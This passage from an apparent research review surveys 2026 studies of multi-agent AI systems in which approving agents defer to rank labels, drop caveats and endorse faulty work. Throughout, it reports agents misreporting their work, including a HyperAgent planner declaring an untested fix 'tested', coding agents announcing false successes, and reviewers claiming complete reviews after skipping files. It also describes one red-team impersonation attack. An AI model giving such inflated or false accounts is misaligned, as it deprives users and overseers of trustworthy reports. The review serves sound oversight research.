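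Scoring errors can also make surviving doubts appear lost. In an early version of Kwon's test of labeled fields, the scoring program couldn't read replies that listed two surviving hedges, so it counted both as lost. Fixing this reduced the apparent advantage of labeled fields in that version from 9.3 points to 4.0. Kwon's access experiment is less vulnerable to such errors because it counts decisions, and an agent that grants access has acted on the claim whatever doubts it expressed.

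## Experiments on rank and role labels among AI agents

The handoff experiments changed what one agent told the next, while other researchers kept the message the same and changed the sender's rank. Most of the rank experiments found that lower-ranked agents deferred to higher-ranked ones. This is the reverse of a common explanation of rubber-stamping, which is that superiors trust the people who report to them.

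### A false claim from a vice-president

In one of Ma and colleagues' simulated workplaces, a reviewer must write the official explanation of a 47-minute payments outage. An internal update caused the outage by cutting database connections from 200 to 20, but another agent tells the reviewer that an outside vendor caused it. The records contradict this, since the company's own errors began about two minutes before the vendor's first one. The reviewer sees the records only if it chooses to open them.

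Every run used the same false conclusion, word for word, but its source varied among a vice-president of engineering who controls the reviewer's staffing and performance ratings, a senior lawyer, an engineering intern and an agent with no label. Ten models each played four kinds of reviewer, three times for each source, for a total of 480 runs.

| Source of the claim (120 runs each) | Reviewer opened a relevant record | Reviewer publicly blamed the vendor |
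|---|---|---|
| Vice-president with power | 94 (78%) | 24 (20.0%) |
| Senior lawyer | 111 (93%) | 8 (6.7%) |
| Unlabeled agent | 116 (97%) | 5 (4.2%) |
| Intern | 117 (98%) | 2 (1.7%) |

The gap between the vice-president and the intern is far too large to be due to chance, and nearly all of it comes from reviewers that opened no relevant records. Across all four sources, there were 42 such runs, and the reviewers blamed the vendor in 37 of them. In the other 438 runs, they blamed the vendor twice. This doesn't prove that opening a record keeps a reviewer from blaming the vendor, because the reviewers that skipped the records may have already believed the claim.

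Each reviewer also recorded a private view. Of the 120 reviewers that heard from the vice-president, only 2 published something that contradicted their private view. Most of these reviewers had no objection to withhold, unlike NASA's Rodney Rocha, who wrote an objection and kept it from his superiors.

The setup gave reviewers a reason not to open the restricted records. Opening one used up 20 minutes of a 30-minute deadline, whoever had made the claim. When the claim came from the vice-president, opening a record also added to a tally of career risk, and publishing a correction added more. Reviewers may therefore have skipped the records to avoid these penalties rather than out of trust. Skipping them also looked efficient, since reviewers closed the vice-president's cases in 36 minutes on average, against 43 to 44 for the others, and missed fewer deadlines.

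Four of the ten models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, never repeated the vice-president's false claim, while Grok 4.20 Reasoning repeated it in 8 of its 12 runs. All 480 runs used the same outage, so the rates could be quite different for another incident.

### Title or power

A vice-president differs from an intern in both title and power. To separate the two effects, Ma and colleagues added 48 runs in which the source was either a vice-president or an engineer, and either did or did not control the reviewer's staffing and ratings. The table shows how many of the 12 runs in each group ended with the wrong cause.

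| Source of the claim | With power over the reviewer | Without power |
|---|---|---|
| Vice-president | 6 | 3 |
| Engineer | 7 | 4 |

Power added three wrong reports in each row, and the higher title added none. This suggests that the reviewers responded to what the source could do to them, but the statistics are weak. The 48 runs form 24 matched pairs, and power changed whether the final report was right in only eight of them, seven for the worse and one for the better. If power had no effect, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 7% of the time. For the narrower error of publicly blaming the vendor, only four pairs changed. All four got worse, but chance alone would produce a four-to-none split in either direction one time in eight.

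All of these changes came from DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.20 Reasoning, which Ma and colleagues had chosen because they were easily swayed in the main study. The third model, GPT-5.6 Terra, found the right cause every time.

### Labels that make an agent hold firm

Role names can affect agents even when nobody can punish them. In *Belief in Authority*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) had two copies of GPT-4o, or two of DeepSeek R1, discuss which of two pieces of writing was better. One agent was always called "General Public". The other had an official role such as Judge, a respected one such as Mentor, or an expert one such as Specialist. Over 12 turns, the researchers tracked how often the General Public agent's choice matched the other agent's initial choice.

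With GPT-4o, on the larger of two sets of texts, agreement rose by about 8 percentage points between the first and fourth turns for expert and respected roles, but by less than 2 for official roles. Choi and colleagues conclude that expertise and respect have more influence than official position. Their results for DeepSeek R1 don't support this, because on the same texts agreement rose by 10 to 12 points for all three kinds of role.

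Agreement also rises when neither agent has authority. In conversations between two ordinary GPT-4o agents, it rose from 91% to 99%. Choi and colleagues then kept every word of those conversations but renamed the second agent "Expert". Its first choice now matched the other agent's only 65% of the time, down from 91%. The label seems to have made the second agent less likely to adopt the view it had just heard. GPT-4o often scored the two texts as equal when in authority roles, which may explain some of this drop. DeepSeek R1 rarely did so, and its drop was smaller, from 94% to 85%.

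In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) measured how rank affects both agents in an exchange. Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, each rated how positive a movie review was, then saw the other's rating and could change their own. As equals, they moved toward each other's rating in 42% and 44% of about 500 trials. When one was the "senior expert and team leader" and the other a "junior trainee", the senior agent moved in 24% of trials and the junior one in 59%. Rank thus reduced how often the senior agent moved by about as much as it increased how often the junior one did.

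Credentials alone had little effect. In a pilot that only described the agents' qualifications, the gap between them was 6 points, which could be due to chance. The gap grew to 35 points once the prompts stated whose judgment should take precedence, so GPT-4.1 nano was probably following an instruction about how to weigh two opinions. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model that Barkett paired with it, moved toward its partner in 74% to 78% of trials regardless of its own rank, so a label may have no effect on some models.

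Neither study measured whether deference led to worse judgments. Choi and colleagues chose a task with no right answer so that agents would not agree merely because one of them was correct.

### An experienced doctor's wrong plan

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which five agents handled, in turn, a medical case with a right answer. The first agent added risk scores and the second applied clinical guidelines, which led to the correct treatment, Plan A. The third played a senior clinician with strong biases, who distrusted "paper data" and recommended the wrong treatment, Plan B. The fourth, an auditor, checked for allergies, dosing errors and anything else that would rule a treatment out completely. The fifth, a summarizer, issued the final plan.

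The final plan was A in all ten runs when nothing identified the clinician as an authority. It was B in all ten runs when the auditor and summarizer were told that the clinician was highly experienced, even though the same instructions included a warning that authorities can be wrong. Both agents could see plan A throughout.

All ten runs used the same clinical facts, so the clean split is weaker evidence than the same result across ten different patients would be. The auditor was also told to check procedure and not to add its own clinical reasoning, which gave it little basis for defending the guidelines. Still, adding one sentence about experience was enough to make both later checks endorse an error they had rejected without it.

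### What follows for approvers that outrank drafters

In each of these experiments, the agent that deferred had a lower rank, or at least a less impressive label, than the one it deferred to. The designer of an AI system can create the same situation by calling the drafter a "principal analyst" and the approver a "checker", which may weaken the check.

In most hierarchies, though, the approver outranks the drafter, and the same results suggest that it will be harder to persuade. Barkett's agent changed its position less often as a senior than as an equal, and Ma and colleagues' reviewers almost never repeated a false claim from an intern. These findings suggest a risk that a senior approver will keep its own mistake when a junior drafter is right. They don't support the idea that superiors defer to low-status drafters.

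The idea would have more support if approvers deferred to a subordinate they believed was the expert, as the uninformed superior does in Aghion and Tirole's model. The senior lawyer in the outage experiment is fairly close to such a subordinate, with professional standing but no power over the reviewer, though a lawyer is not an expert on databases. Reviewers repeated the lawyer's false claim more often than the intern's (6.7% against 1.7%), but that difference could be due to chance.

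Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, tested the effect of labeling one agent as the expert in a team of equals. Teams of four agents discussed a problem for four rounds and then voted. In one exercise, they ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a shipwreck, and only one member had the official reasons for the correct ranking. The other members gave that expert too little weight. Even when the researchers told the team who the expert was, using prompts tuned to encourage deference, the team did clearly worse than the expert alone. On five tests of knowledge and reasoning, teams fell short of their best member by 6% to 41%.

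The transcripts show agents compromising between expert and non-expert views. This habit also protected teams from sabotage, since one member instructed to ruin the result did little damage. But a superior who decides alone can adopt the expert's answer even when a voting team could outvote the expert. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would give an approver authority over the drafter and show it the same right and wrong drafts, with the drafter described as a specialist in one condition and a trainee in the other.

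### Experiments with the approver on top

In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ranked the deciding agent above the agents supplying the material. Eight models played the senior role in three institutions, using real cases with altered documents. Each model worked once with only a job title and a task, and once with its duties spelled out.

| Senior role | What was wrong with the material | Failure | Title only | Duties spelled out |
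|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program chair of a conference | Three vague reviews opposed the conference's real decision on a paper, and one detailed review supported it | Followed the vague majority | 48% | 28% |
| Judge | One side's lawyer misstated a fact about the case's history | Repeated the false fact | 3% | 3% |
| Chair of a parliamentary inquiry | Nothing, but each witness attached two limitations to a claim | Cited the claim without either limitation | 47% | 33% |

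The judges had the correct record and almost never repeated the error, though they may have remembered some of these US Supreme Court cases from training. The inquiry chairs' figure is less certain, because three human annotators who labeled a sample put it between 14% and 85%. The figure is more useful for comparing models, whose rates ranged from 20% for Claude Opus 5 to 65% for GLM-5.3-Flash.

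The reviews account for only part of the 48% for program chairs, because the models disagreed with the conference's decision 31% of the time when they read only the paper. The vague majority added 17 points on average, but nothing for Claude Opus 5 and 47 points for GLM-5.3. The chairs did notice quality, since they tended to side with the detailed reviews when there were two vague and two detailed ones, but a large enough majority could outweigh it. Spelling out the duties removed the extra 17 points, but it also reduced the chairs' agreement with a well-argued majority from 99% to 91%.

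The conference had two levels of approval. An area chair read the paper, the reviews and the authors' reply, then recommended a decision. The program chair read the recommendation and the same documents before deciding. With the simpler prompt, the two agreed in 933 of 944 cases. Even if the program chair was correcting a recommendation that went against the conference's real decision in all 11 disagreements, it still approved about 98% of such recommendations, so its approval was almost useless as evidence. When the program chair was instructed to decide independently and to overrule an area chair who had just counted votes, the two still agreed 95% of the time.

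This result may not show a superior deferring to a subordinate, because both agents ran on the same model and had the same files. The program chair might have made the same decision without seeing any recommendation. Xie and colleagues did not test that, and they had no comparison group without ranks. Laziness is an unlikely explanation, because the chairs typically opened every file, unlike the reviewers who believed the vice-president, who mostly failed to look at the evidence.

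Putting one agent in charge of others may also make little difference. In August 2026, Anthropic let swarms of agents build video games for 12 hours. One version of the instructions told the agents to take assignments from a named "CEO", and the results were much the same as without one. But the games were bad in every version, so the test was unlikely to show a benefit. Assigning work is also different from approving it, so the result may not apply to review.

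Any replacement that Ali's reviewers chose took effect, which gave them more authority than Xie and colleagues' program chairs needed to use. In the first version of the experiment, which asked the reviewer to recommend a policy, both models replaced most correct proposals with worse ones. Ali then changed the form so that the reviewer had to choose explicitly between keeping the proposal, replacing it and passing the decision on. On 48 tasks, Qwen3-8B now kept every correct proposal, but it also kept 19 of 48 that broke the binding constraint. Mistral-Small-24B replaced all 48 correct proposals with worse ones and repaired 47 of the 48 violations. Neither model ever passed a decision on. Although both had the same rank and instructions, Qwen deferred too much and Mistral hardly at all. Qwen had overruled nearly everything in the first version, and changing the form was enough to make it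 overrule too little.

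## What records of agents' work show

In most of the experiments so far, researchers planted the weak claim or knew the right answer, so they could follow what happened to the error. The log of an ordinary run doesn't mark errors, so someone has to read it afterwards, find where one began and decide whether another agent could have stopped it. But these logs can show whether laundering also happens outside experiments designed to produce it.

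Most logs that researchers have studied come from benchmarks, where agents work on set tasks and nobody relies on the answers. Two studies instead use conversations that software developers had with coding agents while doing their own work.

### An example that became a test result

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, trace a benchmark run of HyperAgent, a system in which a planner directs a navigator, an editor and an executor. HyperAgent had to fix a bug in Matplotlib, a code library for drawing charts. The bug caused one slider to block input to the other controls.

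After the agents changed the code, the executor wrote and ran a script to test the repair. The script opened a chart with a slider that a person would have to operate by hand, and printed only a message about fonts. The executor noted this, but its report to the planner described how to try the slider, concluded that the problem "has been resolved" and ended with "The above output is just an example". The planner thanked the executor for "running the test and providing the results", said the solution "has been tested" and ended the task.

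No agent tried the slider, so the claim that it had been tested was false whether or not the repair worked. A benchmark that grades only the final code would miss the false claim. The planner, which was in effect the approver, received the executor's caveat in the report but left it out when restating the report.

### Evidence that agents did not use

Wang and colleagues took that run from a published collection as an illustration. For their main study, they had the AI model Claude read 95 failed benchmark runs of six multi-agent systems. Of these, 88 were attempts at questions that typically require searching the web or working through files. In 29 runs, the system was Magentic-One, where an orchestrator directs a fixed set of agents. In another 59, a manager assembled a team for each question.

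For each run, Claude identified the earliest error that led to the failure and looked for evidence in the log that contradicted it. In 68 runs (72%), such evidence appeared before the failure. Agents acted on it in only 7 of these runs. In 60 (88%), agents had the evidence but did not act on it. In 41 of those 60, an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

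The study included only failed runs, so the 88% doesn't measure how often agents ignore evidence against their errors. Suppose such evidence turns up in 600 runs. Agents use it in 540, of which 8 fail, and don't use it in the other 60, which all fail. A study of those 68 failures would find unused evidence in 88% of them, even though agents used the evidence in 90% of the 600 runs. For the same reason, the study's figures don't measure how often review succeeds.

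Agents responded to a problem in 34 of the failed runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, and no response fully removed the error. The same selection affects this result, because a run in which the agent fully removed the error would probably have succeeded and dropped out of the sample. The more informative finding is that the new plans typically changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it, so the same problem returned in another form.

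Unlike the agents, Claude was also reading the logs to find missed warnings in a run that had failed, and hindsight makes warnings easier to see. No person checked its judgments about unused evidence, but Wang and colleagues compared where Claude placed the first error with earlier human labels of the decisive mistake. The two were within one step in 59% of 88 runs. When they differed, Claude usually placed the error earlier, often because a plan already contained the wrong assumption that a later agent acted on.

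Some evidence may have gone unused because the run stopped early. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in the full collection, the model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator. In 25 of these, the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had written. A simple text search found these cases, so they don't depend on Claude's judgment. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of the 25, which shows how easily someone looking for the cause of a failure can misread a log.

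Claude labeled 44 runs as cases of incorrect verification, in which a check endorsed something false. Sixteen of these runs began with a wrong decision, 16 with an invented fact, 6 with a garbled handoff, 4 with a misread observation and 2 with a defective task description. An approver has to look for a fact's source to find out whether it was invented, and has to go back to the user's request to catch a garbled handoff. In about a fifth of the runs by assembled teams, the manager had given the team a distorted or different question, so even a careful verifier could have approved an answer to the wrong question.

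### Doubts that later agents turned into facts

Ma and colleagues also searched for errors in logs from outside their simulated workplaces. They drew 100 benchmark runs of seven multi-agent systems from MAST, the collection that includes the HyperAgent example. They chose the runs without looking at MAST's failure labels, and their auditing agent, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, saw neither those labels nor the right answers. The agent reported a problem in 29 runs and supported each report with quotations that a program could locate in the log.

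Later agents repeatedly turned an earlier error or uncertainty into an established fact or a completed step. All seven problems in HyperAgent's nine runs involved a failed, blocked or unfinished check that an agent passed on or recorded as a success. In one, the executor wrote that a library "still needed installation" and included the output it expected from the test. The planner treated this prediction as real output and declared the repair verified. In a run of another system, a planner recorded that a step had failed and then marked it as completed.

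Agents also created the appearance of independent support. In a run of AG2, another of the seven systems, a program assigned arbitrary relevance scores that guaranteed one answer to a multiple-choice question. A second agent ran the program and returned that answer. The final summary presented the agents' agreement as confirmation and described it "as having no assumed values". As in the hypothetical report on wound dressings, several apparent sources came down to one, in this case the invented scores. Five of the six problems in AG2 runs were of this kind.

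The 29 reports don't establish an error rate, because the auditor could have misinterpreted a passage even when its quotation matched the log, and nobody confirmed that the other 71 runs were sound. The total also depends heavily on which systems were chosen, since the auditor found problems in seven of HyperAgent's nine runs but in only 22 of the other 91 (24%). GPT-4o, a 2024 model, produced about half of the logs. The audit is better evidence that the pattern occurs in several separately built systems than of how common it is with current models.

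In a live system, two agents can also confirm each other's conclusions while relying on the same source. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six agents email accounts, a chat service and control of their own virtual computers, then invited 20 researchers to try to break them over two weeks. The study therefore tested the agents under deliberate attack, not on a benchmark or in ordinary use. One researcher emailed two of the agents, pretended to be their owner and warned that an impostor controlled the owner's email and chat accounts.

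Both agents correctly disbelieved the email. But to confirm their judgment, they relied on the owner's chat account, where someone replied that they were still the owner, as an impostor would also have done. One agent called the other's matching conclusion "good redundancy". The second agent's agreement added almost nothing, because both agents trusted the account whose security was in question.

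### Why a true detail can support a false report

An approver that reads only the drafter's report depends on that report being accurate. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents. They used an AI model to help find 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.58% of these, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by announcing a success that hadn't happened. That share grew over time, even as the overall rate of objections fell.

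This method counts a false report only if the developer noticed and objected, so it misses false reports that developers believed, which would be the clearest cases of weak work passing as sound.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, reduced this problem by sampling reports whether or not anyone had complained. They compared the claims in 435 reports from real sessions with logs of what the agents had done. One author made the judgments and another verified them. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went further than the evidence, and 57 reports had three or more such claims. Most individual claims were sound. The accuracy scores for their detection methods imply that about a fifth of the claims they could settle were unfaithful.

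All 435 reports came from SWE-chat, a collection of sessions that developers on public projects agreed to share. Tang and colleagues, who used the same collection for part of their data, found that Claude models produced about 95% of its labeled responses. The 37% figure may therefore not hold for other models or for private companies. It also includes both trivial and serious errors.

To learn what kinds of claims go wrong, Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims that a developer had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. About 69% overstated what the agent had achieved, often alongside real work:

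| What the agent had really done | What it reported | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Merged changes, passed 225 tests and uploaded the code | "Done" | The code had gone to the wrong place, so the change request that the developer wanted updated was still the same |
| Uploaded a fix and seen a healthy result from the live service | "deployed and healthy" | The result was for an older version without the fix |
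| Started a plugin successfully in a test with a simulated client | The plugin should "start normally" | It froze when the developer tried it in the real application |

A passing test supports a claim only to the extent that the test would have been likely to fail if the claim were false. The 225 tests checked the code and would have passed wherever the agent had uploaded it. They were evidence that the code worked, but not that the agent had delivered it correctly. "Done" covered both claims, so a reader could easily take the tests as evidence for both.

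This is a problem even for an approver that gathers its own evidence. If it reran the 225 tests, it would get the same result and could honestly report that it had checked the work, but it would have no evidence about the delivery. A reader who confirms one detail of a report may also trust the rest more. That is often reasonable, but it fails when the true and false claims have different causes.

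In one of the cases, an agent was trying to explain why an application played no sound. An assessment it had delegated to another agent suggested that one audio component might not be receiving a signal. The final report stated that the component's output "doesn't carry audio data", although no test had isolated it as the cause. This handoff took place in real use, and the hedge was lost, as often happens in simulated workplaces.

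Yang and colleagues also tested whether an AI model could find the unfaithful claims when it had both the report and the log. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to look for such claims without further guidance, it missed 40% of them and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. When they gave it the patterns they had found in the admitted cases, it missed 13% and wrongly flagged 2% of the sound ones. If a claim passed the guided check, the odds that it was sound rose by a factor of about 7.5, compared with 2.4 for the unguided check. The researchers caution that their own annotations may contain some of the same errors as the model's.

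Human developers read these reports during the sessions. Neither study of real use measured how often a second AI agent would have approved the false claims, and Yang and colleagues leave the question of whether such claims spread to other agents to future work.

### Reviewers that skipped files

An approver can also misreport its own work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a benchmark in which agents review a set of files and report what they found. The five tasks include auditing the security of a billing service, deciding whether a payments service is ready for release, and vetting mathematical proofs. The researchers planted one to four defects in each task. Twelve models carried out 1,140 runs, the proprietary ones in the same command-line tools their customers use.

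All the files fitted within each model's context. The test for whether an agent had opened a file was lenient, requiring only one line unique to that file. Even so, agents left at least one file unopened in 68% of runs. An AI judge then compared their reports with the files they had opened.

| Files opened and what the agent reported | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32% |
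| Skipped files and disclosed it | 152 | 77% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 213 | 42% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58% |

Agents misled the reader in 80% of the incomplete reviews, either by claiming to have covered everything or by not saying that they hadn't. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Even if every agent that opened all the files had said so, only 366 of 775 claims of a complete review (47%) would have been true.

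Agents that disclosed a gap in their review missed the most defects, partly because many of these runs were proof reviews, where defects were especially hard to find. But the disclosure told readers that the review was incomplete. When an agent falsely claimed to have checked everything, readers had no reason to look further.

The agents reported a defect 83% of the time when all the lines needed to identify it had appeared in their context, and only 2% of the time otherwise. A false claim of complete coverage therefore often hid a failure that more reading would have prevented.

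Smyth and colleagues then ran 1,200 more reviews with six of the models, either requiring or forbidding subagents. With subagents, agents were more likely to open every file. But when a review was still incomplete, they failed to disclose this 83% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. This rate was higher with subagents among Claude models and did not fall significantly among GPT models.

The two groups of incomplete reviews are not quite comparable, because delegation may have turned the easier ones into complete reviews. The handoff is another possible explanation, which the experiment did not test. An orchestrator that receives only its subagents' final messages can't see which files they skipped, so it may repeat a false claim without having seen anything that contradicts it. Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation for Opus 5, which Smyth and colleagues quote, that the model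 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

The researchers made the collections of files large and the defects hard to find, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behavior. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. The 68% and 80% figures therefore come from demanding reviews, and agents may do much better on a short document.

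### Proofs without a reference answer

An approver's judgment matters most when there is no known answer to check the work against. *VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes a system that searched for a proof on an open mathematical problem. Two people exchange messages while an adversary erases some of them, and the problem is to find the largest fraction of erasures that a code can withstand. Mathematicians had already shown that a code can withstand three-fifths and that none can withstand two-thirds.

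In this system, one agent writes an attempted proof and a coordinator decides whether the attempt claims to be complete. If it does, three approvers, running on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, must all accept it. Over three runs lasting 187 hours and costing $5,694, 12 attempts reached the approvers and none passed.

In 10 of the 12 cases, the Claude approver returned an error or a reply that the software couldn't read, and the system recorded this as a rejection, so even a perfect proof would have failed. The unbroken run of rejections, like the FBI unit's unbroken agreement, is therefore weak evidence of how strictly or how well the approvers judged the work. The software also gave its operators no sign that approval had become impossible.

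Gemini approved three attempts that GPT rejected, all of which gave the answer as two-thirds. Its reviews included the phrase "mathematically rigorous, complete, and elegantly resolves the open problem". If Gemini had been the only approver, the system would have announced a solution three times. No expert examined the three attempts, so the study's false approval rate is unknown.

This is some evidence that an approver from another company is worth having, but it doesn't show why. Gemini had written 10 of the 12 attempts, so at least one of the three it approved was its own. Xu and colleagues point out that GPT's objections may have helped because GPT was a different model, because it was not grading its own work, or because it was a second opinion.

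The system also reused its reviews in a way nobody had intended. One agent collected lemmas, small results that might help later attempts, from both the proofs and their reviews. Every review was of an attempt the system had rejected, yet 24 of the 93 stored lemmas came from reviews. One reads "Balancing *p* with 1/2 − *p*/8 gives *p* = 4/9, not 5/8." The arithmetic is correct, but the reviewer wrote it to show that a proof's calculation was wrong. A later agent that retrieved the lemma would see what looked like an established result about the problem.

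The other 69 lemmas came from attempts that no panel had approved either, so the library made unverified work look like a collection of results. When agents queried the library, 174 of the 1,469 answers cited at least one lemma taken from a review. Xu and colleagues did not test whether those lemmas made later proofs worse.

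## Trials of review that checks evidence instead of the report

If approvers let weak work through mainly because they rely on what the drafter wrote, the same approvers should do better when they get evidence from elsewhere. Several trials from 2025 and 2026 changed the evidence that approvers received. Using a reviewer from another model family or adding a critic doesn't test this idea, because both change who argues about the draft.

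### The same reviewers with better evidence

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, had the same six models review patches by GPT-5.4 under two conditions. A patch is a change to a program meant to fix a reported problem. In one condition, reviewers saw the patch with an organized but unchecked list of requirements and possible gaps. In the other, they also saw the results of the official tests for that problem. The table gives the share of the 90 defective patches, then of the 32 good ones, that each reviewer rejected.

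| Reviewer | Unchecked evidence | With official test results |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70% / 75% | 98% / 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 43% / 44% | 91% / 47% |
| Qwen3-235B | 28% / 19% | 90% / 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% / 62% | 100% / 0% |

The reviewers rejected good patches almost as often as bad ones when they were given unchecked evidence. When they were given the test results, five of the six approved fewer bad patches and rejected fewer good ones, and a model with 8 billion parameters did about as well as much larger models.

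This supports the explanation, but it is a best case. The same official tests decided which patches counted as good, so the reviewers in effect had the answer. Even so, Qwen-2.5-72B rejected nearly half of the good patches.

A new problem has no official tests, so Guo and colleagues also had a language model write some. They kept a test only if the old program failed it, then ran it on the patched program. Llama-3.1-8B reviewed the 85 of 121 cases that no automatic check could settle. This system rejected 76% of the defective patches but also 66% of the correct ones. Only 30% of the patches that passed a generated test were correct, hardly more than the 26% of all patches.

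A test can also miss the case that matters. In one task, a program had to reject any value other than true or false. GPT-5.4's patch looked correct and came with its own test, but the patched program still accepted the number 1 because Python treats 1 as equal to true.

### Repairs in the simulated workplaces

Ma and colleagues used their records of failed runs to repair the workflows. One agent diagnosed a failure, another changed the workflow and a third reviewed the change. The researchers then ran each of five repaired workflows 20 times, always with GPT-5.6 Sol.

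In the payments outage, reviewers had repeated a vice-president's false claim. The fix was to require an evidence check before anyone could write the official report. The checker did not see the vice-president's claim. It compared the proposed cause with the company's records, including whether the cause fit the order of events and whether the records ruled out other causes. With this check, all 20 reports were complete and none blamed the vendor. An earlier version of the check had blocked well-supported reports.

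A result of 0 in 20 is compatible with a true error rate of up to 16%. GPT-5.6 Sol was not one of the ten models that played the reviewer in the original outage experiment. The most closely related models in that experiment, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, never repeated the vice-president's claim, even without the check. Across all models and sources, reviewers repeated the claim in about 8% of runs. At that rate, 20 runs would include no such error about 18% of the time.

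The discount workflow improved less clearly. Its repair strengthened the final check to stop the email from describing an unfinished approval as finished. After the repair, all 20 runs sent an email, and 3 misstated the decision's status. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra had made this kind of error in 5 of 30 runs before the repair, so the stronger check may have had no effect.

The outage checker could consult the original records, but the discount checker had only documents that other agents had written, with no authoritative record of the committee's decision. In the three failures, either an out-of-date summary had overwritten a real approval or an earlier document had already presented the discount as approved. The difference between the two repairs fits the idea that approvers need evidence from outside the chain of reports, though Ma and colleagues did not design the repairs to test it.

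A third repair let an agent sign a contract only after a substantive legal review of it. The repair blocked all 20 signatures, correctly, since every contract had a planted defect. But a program that blocked every contract would have scored the same.

The auditing agent then examined all 100 repaired runs and reported 30 further problems. Ma and colleagues judged that 28 had real consequences. In one workflow, the repair kept payments to each customer under a shared limit, but when the finance department rejected a payment, another agent sometimes issued it again under its own authority. Audits before the repairs had also found problems beyond the planted ones, so the repairs may not have caused all 28.

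### Where in the chain to check

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, tested whether the timing of a check matters. Their chain had four agents: a researcher that took figures from company filings, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer without access to the filings. They planted 346 wrong numbers in the researcher's output across 140 questions. A simple program then compared the numbers in the text with reference figures, either once at the end or after every handoff.

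| Outcome | No check | Check at the end | Check after every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors corrected | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Planted errors still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The check at the end could not change a report, because it ran after the last agent had finished and no agent received its findings. The small differences between the first two columns, including the 0.28-point gap in quality, must therefore be chance variation. Chance variation of that size makes the lower score for checks at every handoff harder to interpret.

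Singh and Pawar argue that late checks fail because calculations and prose obscure the original number. For example, once an analyst has turned a wrong cost figure into a growth rate, a checker has to work backwards to find the error. Another of their experiments partly supports this. A program with the reference figures recognized 92% of the planted errors in the researcher's output but 67% in the final report. GPT-4o, which did not have those figures, recognized 72% in the researcher's output and 51% in the final report.

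However, a late check that can recognize two-thirds of the errors would be useful if it could send the report back. The experiment therefore shows that checks are useful when someone acts on them, but only suggests that earlier checks are better. It also favored early checks by planting every error before the first handoff, whereas a real writer or analyst can introduce errors later.

Even the checks after every handoff corrected fewer errors than they caught. In about a third of the cases caught, the next agent removed the wrong number without putting in the right one, which left a gap in the report.

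### Completion claims

A report that a task is finished is simple to check, because a program can often look at the result. In *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026) asked agents running on seven models to copy a file to another storage site and confirm that it had arrived. A program outside the agent's session checked the site every three seconds until a 30-second deadline. The file arrived in time in 33 of 56 trials with the service working normally.

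| Basis for accepting the task as complete | Failed tasks accepted (of 23) | Successful tasks accepted (of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 21 | 24 |
| No failed calls or service alarms | 14 | 32 |
| An AI judge reading the agent's log and answer | 0 | 13 |
| One look at the storage site when the agent reports | 1 | 33 |

Agents claimed completion 45 times, and 24 of those claims (53%) were true. Since 59% of all tasks had succeeded, a claim of completion was no evidence that a task had succeeded. When one look at the site indicated success, the odds that the task had succeeded rose about 23-fold. The comparison somewhat favors looking at the site, because the same kind of observation determined which tasks counted as successful.

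Evidence did not help these agents much when they could decide for themselves what it proved. In 20 of the 21 false reports, they had looked at the system before claiming success. In six cases, they saw that nothing had arrived and reported completion anyway. In five, they took the successful submission of a transfer as proof of arrival, and in four, they read the size of the whole folder instead of the file.

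Checking the system once is not always enough either. When the task was to delete a file from every site, 16 of 56 attempts failed. Agents reported 12 of the failed attempts as complete, and 9 still passed a single check of the system made at the time of the report. Orzechowski and colleagues warn that a single check can take place while the system is still partway through a change.

They then made the program's verdict binding, so a task counted as complete only after the program detected the required result. In the copying task, all 56 normal trials ended with the file in place, 29 of them after a failed first attempt. When an artificial delay made the deadline impossible to meet, 53 of 56 trials eventually succeeded and the other three ended as unverified. No later observation contradicted any of the 109 accepted completions.

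Salas (2026), in *Correct Is Not Governed*, applied a similar rule to the paperwork for taking on a new supplier. A program called MATRIX closes a task only when the task's receipt, a record of the completed work, contains the evidence the task requires. In the test, one of six completion claims lacked the required evidence. Without MATRIX, the workflow accepted the claim and closed itself in all three runs, even though the model had reviewed its own plan beforehand. With MATRIX, the task stayed open in all three. In a follow-up, the task closed after a retry supplied valid evidence. Three runs of one invented scenario show that the program works as designed, but not how often a real company would need it.

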